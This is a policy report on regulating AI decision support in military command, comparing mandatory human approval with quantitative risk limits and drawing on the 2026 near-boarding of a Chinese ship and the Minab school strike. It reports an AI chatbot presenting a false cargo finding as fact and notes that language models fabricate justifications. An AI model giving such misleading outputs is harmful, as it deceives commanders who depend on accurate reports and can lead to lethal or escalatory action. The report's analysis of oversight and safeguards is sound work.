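# Governing AI decision support in military command: fixed requirements or quantitative risk assessment

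## AI decision support in a military command and two ways to govern it

An AI decision support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to inform a human military decision but does not carry it out. Armed forces use such systems to summarise intelligence, combine sensor data, propose targets and draft plans. The systems make mistakes, and since headquarters began using language models, one worry has been hallucinations, which are false or unsupported outputs presented as fact. Governments can respond in two broad ways. They can require particular safeguards, usually a person who must approve the output, or they can set a limit on the risk from errors and let the armed forces decide how to stay within it.

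### What a command staff does

The commander of a brigade, a formation of a few thousand soldiers, does not plan alone. A staff of officers, each responsible for a field such as intelligence, artillery or supply, turns incoming information into options and then turns the commander's choice into orders. The US Army trains its staffs in a set sequence for this, the military decision-making process, and Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, notes that units do better in exercises when they have practised it beforehand. An older Army manual, the Department of the Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, lists seven steps:

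1. Receipt of mission. An order arrives from the headquarters above. The staff works out what it demands and by when, and sends its own units an early warning.
2. Mission analysis. The staff sets out what it knows about the enemy, the ground and its own forces, and what it is only assuming.
3. Course of action development. Planners devise one or more ways of doing the job: where to mass troops, in what order to move, what the reserve is for.
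4. Course of action analysis. They play each option through against the enemy's likely responses.
5. Course of action comparison. They weigh the options against each other.
6. Course of action approval. The commander chooses.
7. Orders production. The staff writes the plan up as an order that other units can carry out.

Once fighting has begun, targeting runs alongside planning. It can take minutes, whereas planning a brigade operation takes about a day. Someone detects an object, someone judges whether it is a lawful target and worth attacking, the staff chooses a weapon, a commander orders the strike, and someone checks what it hit.

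### Where AI enters

Three staff officers of the 101st Airborne Division, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, describe how their brigade used AI through a whole planning cycle at a training centre in Louisiana. They fed the division's order into a tool that extracted tasks, constraints and deadlines, and sent their battalions a warning order within an hour. A second tool drafted the mission analysis. The plans officer later talked through the operation at a map for twenty minutes, and thirty minutes after he finished, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a draft order in the correct Army format. The brigade kept AI out of course of action development and any decision to accept risk or authorise fire.

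Other parts of the Army divide the work between AI and people differently. COA-GPT, an experimental planning tool that the Army took to a large exercise in California in July 2026, generates and compares courses of action, which is work the brigade reserved for people. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) says the aim is to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. The results of an experiment at the Army's staff college, published in Small Wars Journal, fell between these two approaches. AI sped up the text-heavy parts of mission analysis, but people still had to check realism and graphics and make the final judgement.

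The main American platform for targeting is Maven Smart System, whose lead software contractor is the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS, describes how it works. Maven combines many streams of data on one map; the version at US Central Command drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone video and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a potential target, and a human analyst is responsible for validating the label. The user can then select the target, compare the available aircraft or guns by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same screen. Language models also let analysts ask Maven questions in ordinary English, upload documents, and request possible courses of action.

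AI decision support is no longer marginal in the US military. The Pentagon's AI chief says in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened it to all of its commands in October 2026. According to CSIS, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what had been possible before.

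CSIS also holds that Maven speeds up targeting without any loss of analytical rigour, but the support for this is thin. Its figures cover output and manpower but do not count mistakes. In one exercise series, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war cell that had drawn on more than 2,000. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

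### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, define an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without human input at the time. Decision support differs because a person still has to act on its output. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, draw the same boundary by excluding software that steers a missile in its last seconds or controls a swarm of drones. They sort the remaining uses into three groups of tasks: situational awareness, planning and execution, and prediction. Commercial products tend to cover all three.

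Whether a system counts as decision support depends on who takes the last step, which reveals little about how much the software has shaped the decision. A new Pentagon tool set, Agent Network, uses AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) to scan intelligence feeds continuously and offer commanders options within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that it does not autonomously select or strike targets, so it counts as decision support. But *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, an International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) study, describes how one system can merge several steps of staff work, each previously involving a person, into a single output. The only human role left may then be to approve or refuse the finished proposal.

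Wood and colleagues also distinguish decision support systems that process intelligence from those that nominate targets. Primer's software, which transcribes, translates and summarises intercepted Russian speech, is an example of the first kind, and Lavender, which the Israeli military has used to score individuals by how likely they are to be a threat, is an example of the second. Both kinds can make the same error at the same rate, but an error in nominating a target is closer to causing a death.

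### Three faults that look alike

Suppose a staff officer asks an AI system about a bridge. A language model might hallucinate, summarising forty reports and stating that an armoured company crossed the bridge last night when none of the reports mentions a crossing. A vision model might misclassify a real object, labelling a fuel lorry in drone footage of the bridge as a missile launcher. The system might also work correctly but use stale data, reporting that the building beside the bridge is a barracks based on a database entry that was true two years ago, although the soldiers have since moved out.

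The three errors can look identical on a commander's screen, but different checks catch them. Someone who goes back to the forty reports will find the hallucination. Only a fresh look at the building will catch the error about the barracks, because the source exists and agrees with the output. For the lorry, an analyst has to look at the picture, which has to be clear enough to show whether the output is right.

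The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) also applies "hallucination" to vision models that "see" an object that is not there. That fits the definition, since nothing in the world supports the output. A wrong label on a real vehicle is better called misclassification, partly because it usually has different causes. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model that learned to recognise flooded buildings from aerial pictures of Houston and might not perform well over Germany or Russia. Training data can become stale, just as a database can. The ICRC warns that an enemy who behaves deceptively can quickly make training data obsolete.

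Some hallucinations are easier to catch than others. An Army doctrine writer told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that the most common kind in his office is an invented source, such as a 1994 journal article by a Colonel Jones, which a single search can expose. The brigade in Louisiana met harder cases. Its tools produced plausible names for control measures (the lines and points on a map that coordinate units) that appeared nowhere in the original order, and gave travel times that were wrong by 30 to 60 minutes. A reader can look up a name, but checking a travel time means redoing the calculation, which is the work the tool was meant to save. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reported a similar weakness in Donovan, a planning tool that was poor at computation and spatial reasoning.

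The brigade's section chiefs caught the errors they describe, but nobody can tell from their account how many others they missed. Asking the model to justify its answers is not much of a safeguard either, since CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists fabricated justifications among the ways language models mislead users.

### What risk means

Whether a hallucination matters depends on its consequences. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civil reactors, has long experience with this kind of judgement. Its *Risk Assessment in Regulation* defines risk as the probability of an accident together with its consequences, and gives three examples. A unicyclist falls often but seldom gets hurt, so the risk is low. A parachute rarely fails, but the failure can kill, and the NRC rates that risk as moderate. Climbing Everest combines a high probability of an accident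 with grave consequences.

The invented Colonel Jones is a minor error, comparable to a fall from a unicycle. A hallucinated missile launch in an early-warning centre would be closer to a parachute failure, but much worse, because it would endanger millions of people who had not chosen to take the risk.

In the simplest calculation, expected harm is the probability of an error multiplied by the harm it causes and by the number of uses. Suppose, for illustration, that one strike in a thousand hits a false target and each such strike kills five civilians. A force that makes 100 strikes a day should expect five deaths every ten days. At 1,000 strikes a day, the pace in Iran, it should expect five every day. The error rate is the same in both cases, so a commander who is told only that the software is as accurate as the old staff cannot tell whether the risk has gone up.

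### Two kinds of rule

A prescriptive requirement specifies the safeguard, while a performance-based requirement specifies the result and leaves the means open. The NRC illustrates the performance-based approach with a skydiving law that could require a parachute to open above 5,000 feet without specifying whether a rip-cord, an automatic device or some other method opens it. A prescriptive law would specify the device, so an inspector would check the pack for it. To enforce the performance-based law, an inspector would need evidence of the height at which parachutes actually open.

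A prescriptive rule for a military command might require an officer to approve every target an AI system nominates. A performance-based rule might cap the fraction of strikes that result from a false AI output and let the command choose how to meet that limit, whether through human review, a second sensor, a better model, or not using AI for that task.

This choice is easily confused with the one between deterministic and risk-informed rules. In the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), deterministic rules take no account of how probable an event is, while risk-informed rules do. The parachute rule is performance-based but not risk-informed, because it contains no probability. In another NRC example, the law requires each skydiving company to assess its own risks and reduce the largest, which is risk-informed but not performance-based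 because it sets no target. A ceiling on the yearly probability of an accident is both, and Saltini and Pan propose one for accidental nuclear launch. The familiar rule that a human must approve is neither, because it requires a particular safeguard regardless of how likely an error is.

In practice, regulatory regimes mix the two approaches. In *Guidance for Performance-Based Regulation*, written for NRC staff, Kadambi (2002) compares two ways of ensuring that a reactor's backup diesel generators will start. The regulator can dictate maintenance, tests and inspections at fixed intervals, or it can require 95 percent reliability and let the operator decide how to achieve it. Kadambi expects "a blend of the two" to be the best answer in many cases. Saltini and Pan, who favour a numerical limit, accept that nuclear regulators have kept some prescriptive requirements because objective performance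 criteria are not always available.

Kadambi also sets conditions on when a performance rule is suitable. The most important is margin, which means that failure to meet the standard must not create an immediate danger, so that there is time to correct the problem. The parachute rule has this margin because a jumper whose canopy opens at 4,500 feet has broken the rule but is still alive, and the company can find out what went wrong before the next jump. A false target may leave no such time, because the strike itself could be the first sign that the error rate is too high. A command could create some margin by counting errors earlier, while section chiefs are still correcting drafts, provided that it keeps the count and that the errors people catch are a fair guide to the ones they miss.

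The prescriptive rule guarantees that an officer looks at the output, but it does not establish how often the officer will notice that a fluent, well-formatted statement is false. Both kinds of rule assume that someone knows which systems are running. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) reports an intelligence security official's statement that keeping track of how every AI agent in the department performs is a major challenge, and adds that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

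Most regimes will combine fixed requirements, such as a human check, with measured limits on risk. Which of the two they should mainly rely on to guard against hallucinations depends heavily on how often people catch these errors, and on whether anyone can estimate the rate of those they miss.

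## How a false AI output can reach a commander and lead to action

A chatbot's false answer harms nobody while it stays on an analyst's screen. It becomes more dangerous as other people act on it, because each usually knows less than the last about its source. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, one such answer nearly led armed Americans to board a Chinese ship.

### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September 2026, describes a false report that circulated across the US military. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), a Special Operations Command analyst had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo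 manifest. The chatbot drew on open sources and classified signals intelligence, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Forces prepared to board the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered the chatbot's error and called off the boarding.

The account rests on anonymous sources. Four sources described plans to intercept the ship, according to CNN's text as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two and another source said that military aircraft were in the air. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The plan is therefore better supported than the most quoted line about it, which is one person's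 guess at how China would have reacted. Schuler writes that the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. Central Command, the headquarters for operations in the region, did not immediately respond either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

### From a question to a boarding party

The path begins with the analyst's question. The analyst chooses which documents to give the model and how to word the request, and both choices affect the answer. Asking "Could this cargo be meant for a nuclear programme?" is more likely to produce an alarming reply than asking "What is this ship carrying?" Nobody has published what this analyst typed. Later readers of an intelligence report see the finding but not the question behind it, unless someone has kept the question. An easy check is to save the prompt and the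 list of documents and attach them to the model's output.

The chatbot then produces an answer that no longer keeps its sources separate. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) quotes CNN as saying that the chatbot "fused together open-source intelligence with secret signals intelligence in government holdings". A reader of a fused answer cannot easily tell which part rests on an intercept, which on a public website and which on nothing. This weakens a standard defence against bad intelligence, which is to check information against multiple sources. Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* in China's Global Times, cites Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, who recommends this traditional discipline. The advice is sound, but a chatbot's answer can look as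 if several sources agree when only one of them, or none, supports the claim. The analyst has to separate the answer into its claims and find the line in the manifest or the intercept that supports each one.

The analyst, with the underlying intelligence to hand, was best placed to catch the error, but The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that the analyst missed it. Time pressure may have contributed, since TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* mentions mounting pressure on analysts to use AI to put out reports faster. In Keating (2026), *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, recalls that bad intelligence officers never briefed colleagues on the uncertainty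 in their data or asked where it came from. She says AI worsens this failing by making it much easier to be confident in the data and much harder to see its origin.

The analyst then had AI rewrite the finding as a formal report. Most officers know that chatbots make things up, so a chat window gives them some warning, which the standard report format removes. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) describes the result as the kind of document that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. That trust had some basis when a trained person had to write every such report by hand, because a well-formed report was modest evidence that somebody had thought about its contents. It no longer is, because a language model can produce the same format in seconds from any input, true or false. The second use of AI also does not serve as a second check, because a model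 asked to format a finding will normally reformat it without checking whether it is true. A reviewer who must trace each important claim to its source before the report goes out could stop the error at this stage. CNN's account, as other outlets relay it, does not reveal whether anyone had that job.

Officials learned that AI had helped produce the report only when they investigated it after it had circulated, so either it had no clear label or nobody noticed one. If three headquarters brief their commanders from the same report, a fourth may hear the claim from all three and mistake the repetition for independent confirmation. A label that stays with the text would help, as would a phone call to the analyst. A common standard for verifying AI output would help more, because readers could then assume that every report had passed the same test. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly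 launches military operation over AI-generated information*, officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different orders and safety standards. Schuler adds that no single standard exists for verifying what the tools produce.

Press coverage of the incident became distorted in the same way, though less severely. CNN says officials examined a report that an analyst had put together. The Jerusalem Post says it was the analyst who found out that AI had generated the report. Ynet credits all four sources with the details about the boarding party and the aircraft. Raw Story places the analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific, whereas Ynet says only that the data came from there. These outlets were working from the original story and published within about a day of it.

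Once planning starts, the staff's attention moves from whether the cargo is nuclear to which ships and aircraft to send, and when. The Maritime Executive writes that commanders treated the report as accurate and began preparing to board. The natural place for a check is the mission analysis, where a staff lists its assumptions. The whole operation depended on the assumption that the cargo was nuclear, and a planner who listed it would have had grounds to ask for a second, independent source.

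Once aircraft are in the air, little time remains to correct an error. Anyone with doubts has to reach someone who can call the aircraft back, and that person has to be willing to halt an operation that many people have worked to prepare. The final review stopped the error at this point. If it had failed, the boarding party would have discovered the error when they opened the cargo, after the confrontation had begun. Shen Yi, a Fudan University professor whom Feng also quotes, wants China and the United States to set up mechanisms that keep technical failures from growing into security crises. These would be a safeguard if every check within the staff failed.

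As a claim moves toward a commander, the people handling it know less about the evidence, and the stakes grow. The analyst could have looked at the manifest but had less reason to think that a war might depend on it. The officials who halted the operation knew exactly what was at stake, but had to trace the claim's source while the aircraft were already in the air. Prompt logs and labels catch few errors by themselves, and matter mostly because they make such late checks quicker.

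### What the public account leaves open

CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. TechSpot reports that an official familiar with the military's AI tools told CNN a government chatbot would probably be a copy of a commercial one with government intelligence added. If so, the two may not differ much in how often they err. The distinction matters more for security, because a public chatbot could have used secret intercepts only if somebody had pasted them in, and for record-keeping, because a government system is more likely to have kept a log that investigators can read.

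Nor could CNN find out what the ship was carrying, which makes it hard to say what sort of mistake the model made. The Maritime Executive writes that the chatbot "made up a conclusion" and, like TechSpot, calls the error a hallucination, while The Straits Times reports only that the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The word "hallucination" fits in the broad sense that the model presented something false as fact. But there are at least three ways to arrive at such an answer:

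- The model may have invented an item that appears nowhere in the manifest. Reading the manifest would expose this.
- It may have found a real item, a pump or a machine part for instance, and misjudged what the part is for. The manifest would then seem to support the answer, and only someone who knows the equipment could correct it.
- The intelligence itself may have been misleading, in which case a human analyst might have drawn the same conclusion.

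Keating points out that we also don't know how the officials found the error. A procedure may have required them to go back to the underlying intelligence before any boarding, one of them may have had a bad feeling, or another agency may have sent information that did not fit. There is no count of similar cases. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before, but did not say how many or how far each one got.

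### Did human oversight fail or work?

The incident supports both answers. People with the authority to stop the operation examined the evidence and stopped it before anyone boarded the ship, as human oversight is meant to ensure, and the ship continued its voyage. But the analyst had already accepted the AI's output, commanders had begun to act on the report, and no one caught the error until forces were preparing to board.

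No outsider knows why the officials looked again, and the reason matters. If the rules require a review of the intelligence before every boarding, the last safeguard worked, and its only faults were that it came late and at some expense. If somebody just happened to ask, the same error could get through next time. To find out whether the safeguard works, an inspector would have to see whether anyone had checked the intelligence behind other boardings, including uneventful ones.

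Keating considers the episode a textbook case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This is plausible for the analyst, although nobody has reported whether the analyst checked the answer and missed the error or did not check at all. It fits the commanders less well, because they apparently did not know that a machine had produced the finding and trusted it as a colleague's report. Training officers to be sceptical of AI would not have helped them unless someone had also told them that AI was involved. Participants in experiments on automation bias usually know that the advice comes from a machine, so the ship case suggests that these experiments cover only part of the problem.

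CNN's sources could describe this incident because officials had found the mistake. If a false report led to a pointless patrol or a search that turned up nothing, the press might never learn of it, and the military might not recognize it as an AI error. Known near misses are therefore a poor guide to how often late checks succeed, because a successful check is part of how they become known.

Humans made every decision in this case, so it falls outside the best-known agreement on AI and nuclear weapons, a 2024 joint statement by the United States and China that AI should not have authority to launch them. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns of a less visible problem in nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures and systems through which states warn about, authorise and use nuclear weapons. AI in the systems that feed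 it may give leaders false confidence in their information. The article therefore recommends that nuclear-armed states examine supporting conventional platforms and sensors as well as the nuclear systems themselves. The chatbot in this case was only reading a cargo manifest, but its answer nearly led one nuclear power's forces to act against another's ship.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. US investigators came to believe that American forces were likely responsible. Reports of the death toll differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* estimates that 120 children were killed. Keating writes of more than 150 dead, mostly children. An NPR text preserved in Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Removes Mention of Bloomberg Journalist's Role* gives more than 165, most of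 them schoolgirls, and TechSpot gives 168. The lowest figure covers only children, which may explain part of the gap.

According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, the inquiry found two central failures: people missed an analyst's note, and the military's systems did not share data. The United States had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the entry. The imagery was seven years old, according to the New York Times.

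The database at the centre of the system, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed to long-standing deficiencies. Old data had already caused trouble in Syria in the mid-2010s, when some target records were 10 or 20 years old.

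American doctrine includes a further, optional check called target vetting, which tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether it started the vetting process. Air Force Times reports that the inquiries came to focus on a similar question, whether a human had verified the target, and that the people asking were still waiting for an official explanation.

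AI's role in the strike is also uncertain. Maven, which had Anthropic's Claude model embedded in it, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder, but that does not establish that it suggested the school. About three weeks into the war, NPR reported that AI's role was unconfirmed and that the Pentagon was still investigating whether Maven had any part in the strike. The reported findings would explain the strike even if a person had picked the target from the same database without AI.

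Palantir has since upgraded Maven. Keating, citing a September 2026 Bloomberg report, writes that the upgrades are meant to make Maven re-review the underlying intelligence before it recommends a target. This could have saved the school only if Maven had access to the tool that held the analyst's note or to a source outside the military, because the same database would have shown the same naval facility. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts have proposed automatically checking targets against public services such as Google Maps and passing any mismatch to a person.

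### Why a rule about hallucinations would miss this error

If the military had adopted strict rules against hallucination before the war, one rule might have required every statement in an AI output to be traceable to a source. That rule would have caught an invented cargo but not the Minab entry, because the official database listed a naval facility. A regulator measuring hallucination rates would also have scored the output as correct, and a better language model would have repeated the same outdated record.

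Ordinary human approval is not much stronger here, because any officer who looked up the target would have found it confirmed in the database. The checks that could have worked are a date on every record with a limit on its age, a link between the analyst's tool and the target database, fresh imagery, and mandatory vetting. But a limit on the age of data would not have helped with the Chinese ship if its manifest was up to date.

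The wording of a numerical limit matters for the same reason. The Minab strike would count toward a cap on strikes that result from false AI outputs only if investigators could show that an AI system had nominated the school, and they might never settle that. It would count either way if the cap covered all strikes against wrongly identified targets, whatever the cause. This broader wording would make the people who run the AI system partly responsible for errors in a database that someone else maintains. It still seems the better choice, because the limit is meant to prevent the deaths, and because it gives a command a reason to fix old records as well as new software.

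AI can also make stale data more dangerous by speeding up targeting, even if it produces no false statements itself. If an analyst needs an hour to vet one target, an illustrative figure, then vetting 1,000 targets takes 125 analysts a full eight-hour day. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs. He called targeting a moribund career field and said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Software that multiplies the number of targets neither updates the records it draws on nor supplies the people to check the targets.

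## Required human oversight: what the rules say and the case for them

Most official rules on military AI are prescriptive, and their most common safeguard is human judgment over the use of force. The main American example, a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, does not apply to chatbots that write intelligence reports or to software that nominates targets. In 2026 the president ordered the directive rewritten, and a Senate committee voted to turn much of it into law.

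### What a fixed rule can demand

Current rules and proposals contain six main kinds of requirement:

- Bans on certain uses. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved text that would keep AI out of any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.
- Human approval. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the think tank IAPS, want a person to review each AI-generated target at every stage of targeting.
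- Minimum time for review. ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group) proposes at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force.
- Testing before use. ARI also wants AI systems to pass a certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. Each would come with a document listing its training data, its known failures and the uses for which it is unfit.
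- Training. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defence and intelligence chiefs 120 days to set up an AI curriculum that covers the limitations of current models.
- Records. The Senate text would make the military keep the data and logic behind the selection of targets, and log failures and near misses in a central repository.

A ban doesn't rely on a tired officer's judgment, but it also loses any benefits of the software, so legislators tend to reserve it for the gravest decisions. The effect of requiring human approval or a minimum review time depends on how the reviewer uses it, and records can prevent an error only if somebody reads them in time.

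Testing requirements are the fixed requirements closest to performance-based rules, because a test with a pass mark regulates the result. Without a pass mark, even a poor system can comply just by being tested. The Senate text comes close to regulating results by making the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that systems work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". But it specifies no failure rate, and Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

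### Directive 3000.09

The central requirement of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive dates from November 2012, and the Pentagon's January 2023 revision left its core unchanged, as Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*.

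The directive applies to two classes of weapon. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". A semi-autonomous one engages only targets that a person has selected. According to a letter from Senator Ruben Gallego to the defence secretary (Gallego, 2026), the directive requires both to work as intended, stay within a set area, let operators end an engagement and resist tampering by an enemy. The directive also sets up a review process for new weapons.

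The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons sets conditions for weapons that attack without further human intervention. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office worked on the 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). The directive also does not require a human in the loop, since its conditions would make no sense if a person had to approve every attack. Officials sometimes say that it does. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official who cited the directive as evidence that a human operator "has always been in the loop". The department may follow a stricter practice, but another administration could drop that practice without changing the directive.

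The 2012 version of the directive aims to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The NRC defines risk in the same terms, probability and consequences. The directive therefore has a risk-based purpose, but it pursues that purpose through required design features and reviews and does not set a maximum acceptable level of risk.

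### Why decision support falls outside it

Suppose Maven nominates a building, an officer approves it and a pilot bombs it. The directive does not cover Maven, even though the software had the most influence on the choice of building, because Maven does not engage targets and so is not a weapon system. The aircraft is a weapon system, but because a person selected its target, it needs no more scrutiny than it did before Maven existed.

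The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as identifying targets and cueing them to an operator, but only when they are part of a weapon system. The same vision model could therefore fall under the directive when it runs on a missile launcher but not when it runs in a headquarters.

This boundary had some logic. In 2012 the worry was that a weapon would attack the wrong thing with nobody able to stop it, and with decision support a person already made the final decision. Rosen and Anderson-Samways call this a "flawed presumption" because the software has narrowed the choice before the person sees it. The example of the Chinese ship supports their argument, since people made every decision there and most of those people were relying on a false finding.

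Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, would replace labels such as "autonomous" with two tests. The system must rely on machine learning in a way that creates risks specific to that technology, such as performing worse in unfamiliar terrain. It must also contribute to decisions or advice on the use of lethal force, with some degree of autonomy, whether or not a human oversees it. They list Maven and Lavender as systems that qualify. A general chatbot that an analyst asks about a cargo manifest probably would not, because at that point nobody is considering force. The harm in that case came from a use that looked clerical, and any rule that starts from a list of dangerous systems will have trouble covering such uses.

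### The rewrite ordered in 2026

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, directing the Secretary of War to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. No public report of a revised directive had appeared by early December, though the Pentagon could have issued one without publicity.

The memorandum suggests what a revision might look like. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to make the most advanced models available "without delay". It also requires that AI be reliable and controllable, orders standard testing methods within 120 days, and holds commanders responsible for lawful use. But it does not call for human approval of anything, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective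 action as needed". A headquarters could meet that definition by noticing bad strikes and then fixing the software, even if nobody had reviewed the targets beforehand.

NSPM-11 also rescinds the Biden administration's 2024 *National Security Memorandum on AI* and its "associated guidance". That guidance included a framework that barred agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop for actions critical to informing or executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Because it covered "informing" the decision, it was one of the few American rules that applied to decision support. The public text of the new memorandum has no equivalent, but it provides for a classified annex, which may contain one.

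A week after the signing, Senator Gallego sent the Pentagon a letter asking how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire caused by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". Covering such recommendations would extend the directive to matters it has never covered. He asked for answers by 26 June. About a week after he sent the letter, NOTUS reported that he had received no reply.

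### The Kelly amendment and the defence bill

Congress could set its own rule through the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets defence policy. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona added a provision to the Senate's fiscal 2027 version that would write Directive 3000.09 into law. According to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, the provision would in effect override the presidential memorandum by preventing the Pentagon from removing people from decisions to use lethal force. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against it, citing its $1.15 trillion cost and the president's decision to go to war with Iran in defiance of Congress.

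Liang traces most of the Kelly amendment's language to a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, with substantial parts of a bill that Kelly wrote with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee's text keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It is more specific than the directive about what this means, requiring that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene, shut it down and take manual control, and that they receive enough data to monitor it.

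NOTUS reports that the Senate text would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". This change attracted little attention, but it may be the most important one for a command staff. Planning attacks is staff work, so the provision would extend the directive's standard from weapons to decision support. The House committee's weaker version told the Pentagon to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind, but left the details to the department.

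It is uncertain whether the Senate's provisions survived negotiations with the House, so the Senate wording is best read as a committee's proposal. The House passed its bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on 22 July, and on 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators from the two chambers had agreed. The House bill's title on research and testing has sections on autonomy in unmanned ships and on data security for AI, but no heading in that title mentions human judgment. That proves little, because AI rules can appear elsewhere in such a bill. Section 1533 of the previous year's act, for example, created a team to assess AI models and was far from the research title. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA*, a one-page summary, promises to accelerate autonomous systems and does not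 mention human oversight.

### Human control between states

International commitments to human control differ in which decisions they cover, and most of them leave out decision support.

| Position | Decisions it covers | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China, 2024 | Use of nuclear weapons | Humans keep control of the decision | Political statement |
| UN Secretary-General, 2023 | Attacks by autonomous weapons | A ban on weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with the law, and regulation of the rest | Call for a treaty by 2026 |
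| ICRC | Any decision on the use of force, including one that software informs | People make the legal judgments, with time and means to challenge the output | Interpretation of existing law |

The statement by the United States and China is easy to support because it requires little of either state. Neither wanted to hand a launch decision to a computer, and the statement doesn't provide for inspections. The Senate's nuclear ban is similarly narrow. It covers the decision to launch, but the committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well. Under either text, a president could personally decide to launch based on a warning that an AI system hallucinated.

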